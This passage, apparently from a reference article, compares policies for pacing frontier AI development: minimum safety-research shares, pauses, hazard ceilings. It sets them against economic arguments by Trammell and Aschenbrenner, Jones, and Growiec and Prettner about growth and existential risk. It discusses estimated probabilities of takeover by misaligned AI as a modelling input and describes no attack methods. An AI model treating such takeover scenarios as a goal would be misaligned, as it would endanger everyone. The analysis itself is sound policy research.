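| Minimum safety share only | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | −10.5 | +24.5 | not calculated |
| Only older models may do AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |

The minimum safety share lowers the risk by 29 points without slowing capability, while a one-year pause that sends all compute to customers lowers it by 12. In this model, most of the benefit of pacing comes from safety research. Extra time helps mainly by letting that research accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive.

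The last column is a version of the half-speed example. When safety research achieves nothing, rules that slow capability growth throughout raise the risk. The early pauses still reduce it a little, because compute keeps growing while the company waits and the company then passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. That helps only if a rapid advance is no more dangerous than a gradual one, which is doubtful.

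The ceiling does poorly partly because of how Gan simulates it. The simulated company slows down only when the hazard reaches the limit, late in the period, when its models are already dangerous. Under learn-then-replay, the company meets the same ceiling with a risk of 2 percent because it prepares in advance. The comparison is weak evidence against ceilings, but a good argument against relying on one alone. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of a catastrophe, so a company could obey the ceiling throughout and still be as dangerous as at full speed.

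The results for weak research also depend on whether the hazards are adjusted. The table uses hazards adjusted so that the risk at full speed is always 75 percent. With these hazards, the ceiling raises the risk to 82 percent when safety research is half as productive. If the hazards are left unchanged when productivity halves, the risk at full speed is 94 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent.

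### How much rests on one group's judgments

The 75 percent risk, the 18 months of development and the 40 percent risk under regulation come from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan models the regulation as a twelve-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Each month of research at the usual level then removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

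The model assumes that a year's pause would help, so it cannot be evidence that one would. Given that assumption, it can be used to work out how much compute safety research would need, when a pause should start and what customers would lose.

Gan mentions other, lower estimates of the danger. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers had median answers of 5 to 10 percent. He reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The 57 and 69 percent thresholds stayed the same, but only because he lowered the ceiling in proportion, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018. At these lower risks, a ceiling of 0.0492 would be much easier to meet. Someone who thinks the danger is small could accept the whole model and still object to giving up 30 months of service.

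Experts disagree at least as much about other technologies. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used a forecasting tournament to estimate the annual risk of human extinction from advances in biotechnology. The specialists' forecasts implied a risk 140 times as high as the forecasts of generalists with good forecasting records.

Gan's companion paper on the allocation of compute finds an option that sacrifices less. A company moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and leaves capability research alone, so no level of capability is delayed. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the development period, or about two months' worth. Gan calculates that the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under the lower starting estimate. But if capability research uses more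 than about 64 percent of the company's compute, taking compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from customers. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that capability research should give up some compute.

### The case for faster growth

Some economists think that concern about catastrophe is usually a reason to speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider all dangerous technologies together, including nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. The total hazard over all of history to come is

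∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Total state hazard is the yearly hazard at each technology level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels with no end date. Faster growth lowers this total by shortening the time spent at each level. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so growth cannot make it more likely. If the hazard does eventually fall, growth gets people to safety sooner. Stopping forever is the worst choice, because even a hazard of 0.1 percent a year leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years.

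Their second argument explains why the hazard might fall. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk therefore rises with technology at first and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. An earlier draft, Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, had also proposed such a curve. There is some evidence, though only correlational, that rich countries behave this way. Clancy notes that the share of research devoted to health has been rising, and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has grown sharply since 1970.

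Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own illustration shows a modest gain from speed. It assumes a hazard today of 0.1 percent a year and a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves raise the first objection to applying this argument to AI, which is that it concerns growth in every technology at once, whereas pacing would slow one dangerous technology and let the rest continue. In one of their examples, the hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology, so protection grows with time regardless of A. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The argument therefore depends on whether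 protection comes from time or from technological progress. AI safety research needs both, since researchers learn from more capable models but also need months to study them.

The argument is also weaker for step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. Suppose the danger per month rises with the speed of progress to the power ζ. At ζ = 1, each advance carries the same danger at any speed, as in the half-speed example. If ζ is greater than 1, hurrying makes each advance more dangerous, perhaps because developers test less. Let v be speed relative to the original plan. The total in the half-speed example becomes

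H = 0.2/v + 0.3v^(ζ − 1).

At ζ = 2, the safest speed is 82 percent of the original, but slowing to it hardly changes the risk. At ζ = 3, the safest speed is 69 percent of the original, and slowing to it lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 39 to 35 percent. In both cases, slowing much further raises the risk again. (This extension of the example is original to this reference.)

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This does not mean that more growth is always safer. They explain that faster growth increases transition risk when the danger rises more than proportionally with speed. Web Smith quotes that passage in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, but he takes the conclusion too far when he writes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting.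 It is outrun." The finding that some growth is safer than none also does not rule out a 60-day waiting period, which is very far from permanent stagnation.

Another objection is that governments may not respond to danger as the theory requires. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a planner always chooses the best level of safety, and they acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse the benefit of speed. Rivalry between AI developers is a reason to expect bad policy. The theory's timescale also fits AI poorly. In their illustration, the hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, as people become richer, while the AI Futures Project expects the most dangerous stage of AI development to last 18 months.

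According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, he objected that consumption drove the risk in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. In the 2024 version, the hazard depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad's objection. The model still assumes that a society can always lower the hazard by spending all its gains from new technology on safety. If that assumption is false, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero.

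A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argued that if the hazard is low today but will peak later, growth moves us towards the peak, and stagnation might be better. Suppose the peak has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, which is a total hazard of 0.69, and today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting a century adds 0.1 to the total, so the wait raises the chance of long-term survival only if it lowers the peak's hazard by more than 14 percent. But a catastrophe a century from now is much better than one next year, because several generations live in between. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only the chance that humanity survives in the long run, so postponement alone has no value in their measure.

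### How much risk growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones instead asks how much danger people should accept in exchange for growth. In one model from his 2016 paper *Life and Growth*, each new technology carries a small chance of disaster, as in Russian roulette. His 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma* applies similar reasoning to AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that both models implicitly set ζ to 1. Under that assumption, the total risk incurred in reaching a given level of technology doesn't depend on speed, so the important decision is where to stop.

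The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A calculation original to this reference shows how much γ matters. Suppose a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, about the figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. Suppose also that AI offers a hundredfold increase in consumption but might kill everyone immediately.

- With γ = 1, the gain makes a year of life 2.15 times as valuable. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of extinction is below 54 percent.
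- With γ = 2, no amount of consumption can make a year of life more than 1.25 times as valuable. Even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above 20 percent.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of AI takeover. They find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if some risk cannot be removed. That preference reverses only if the value of consumption can grow without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and including these would strengthen their case.

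Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that this literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. If nuclear weapons and engineered viruses already threaten everyone, refusing to risk developing AI means living with those dangers for longer. This objection matters a lot for a decision to stop permanently, but little for a delay of a year or two.

Longer lives are a stronger reason to accept risk than greater wealth. If AI doubled life expectancy, people would have twice as many years whatever the value of γ. Those who cared only about how many years they had left would accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death. For them, a delay also means more people die before AI can help. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, so even if AI would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.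 McAleese's guess of one point a year is just above that threshold, and the estimate behind Gan's scenario, 35 points for a single year, is far above it.
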